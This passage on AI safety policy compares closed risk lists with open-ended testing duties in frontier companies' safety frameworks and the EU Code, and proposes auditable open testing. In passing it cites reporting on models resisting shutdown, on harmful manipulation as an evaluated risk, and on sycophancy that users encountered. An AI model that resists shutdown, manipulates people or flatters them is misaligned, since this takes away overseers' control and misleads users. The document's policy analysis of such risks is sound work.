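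The case for open duties is that a closed list encourages companies to work only on risks they can measure. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but the company currently evaluates only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess. AI research may well deserve priority, since faster progress there could speed up all the other dangers. But if difficulty of measurement can limit testing for a named risk, it is likely to limit testing for unnamed risks even more. These documents describe companies' plans, so they can't show which approach prevents more harm.

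A rule can make an open duty less vague by specifying the work instead of the result. It could require a named person to be responsible for the catch-all, a fixed amount of testing without a harm list, and a record of every risk the company considered, with reasons for any it rejected. If a company spends 400 tester-days on named risks, an extra 10 percent would add 40 tester-days of open testing. A regulator could check this without knowing which harms the testers should have found. A company could still do the work carelessly, but the record would make that easier to notice.

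### Have new risks entered testing this way?

Google DeepMind's addition of harmful manipulation in September 2025 is the clearest example of a framework update adding a risk to a company's tests. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the company had developed new evaluations for it, including studies with human participants. The risk was already known, since OpenAI had listed persuasion in 2023 and the EU Code had named harmful manipulation two months before Google's update. Similarly, Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in 2024, after OpenAI had included AI research in its 2023 list.

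These cases show that a risk on one list can be added to another. But none of the three companies reports in its change log that an open-ended search found a risk that was on nobody's list. OpenAI's launch tests for sycophancy came from a failure that users had already experienced, not from its *Preparedness Framework*.

A company could look for new risks, find one and decide not to list it without the public knowing. Under the EU Code, companies send their detailed risk reports to the AI Office. The critique *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that Google's framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

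Information from real use may be a more promising source of evidence about risks outside the lists. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at a July 2026 meeting the AI Office discussed using such information alongside pre-release tests.
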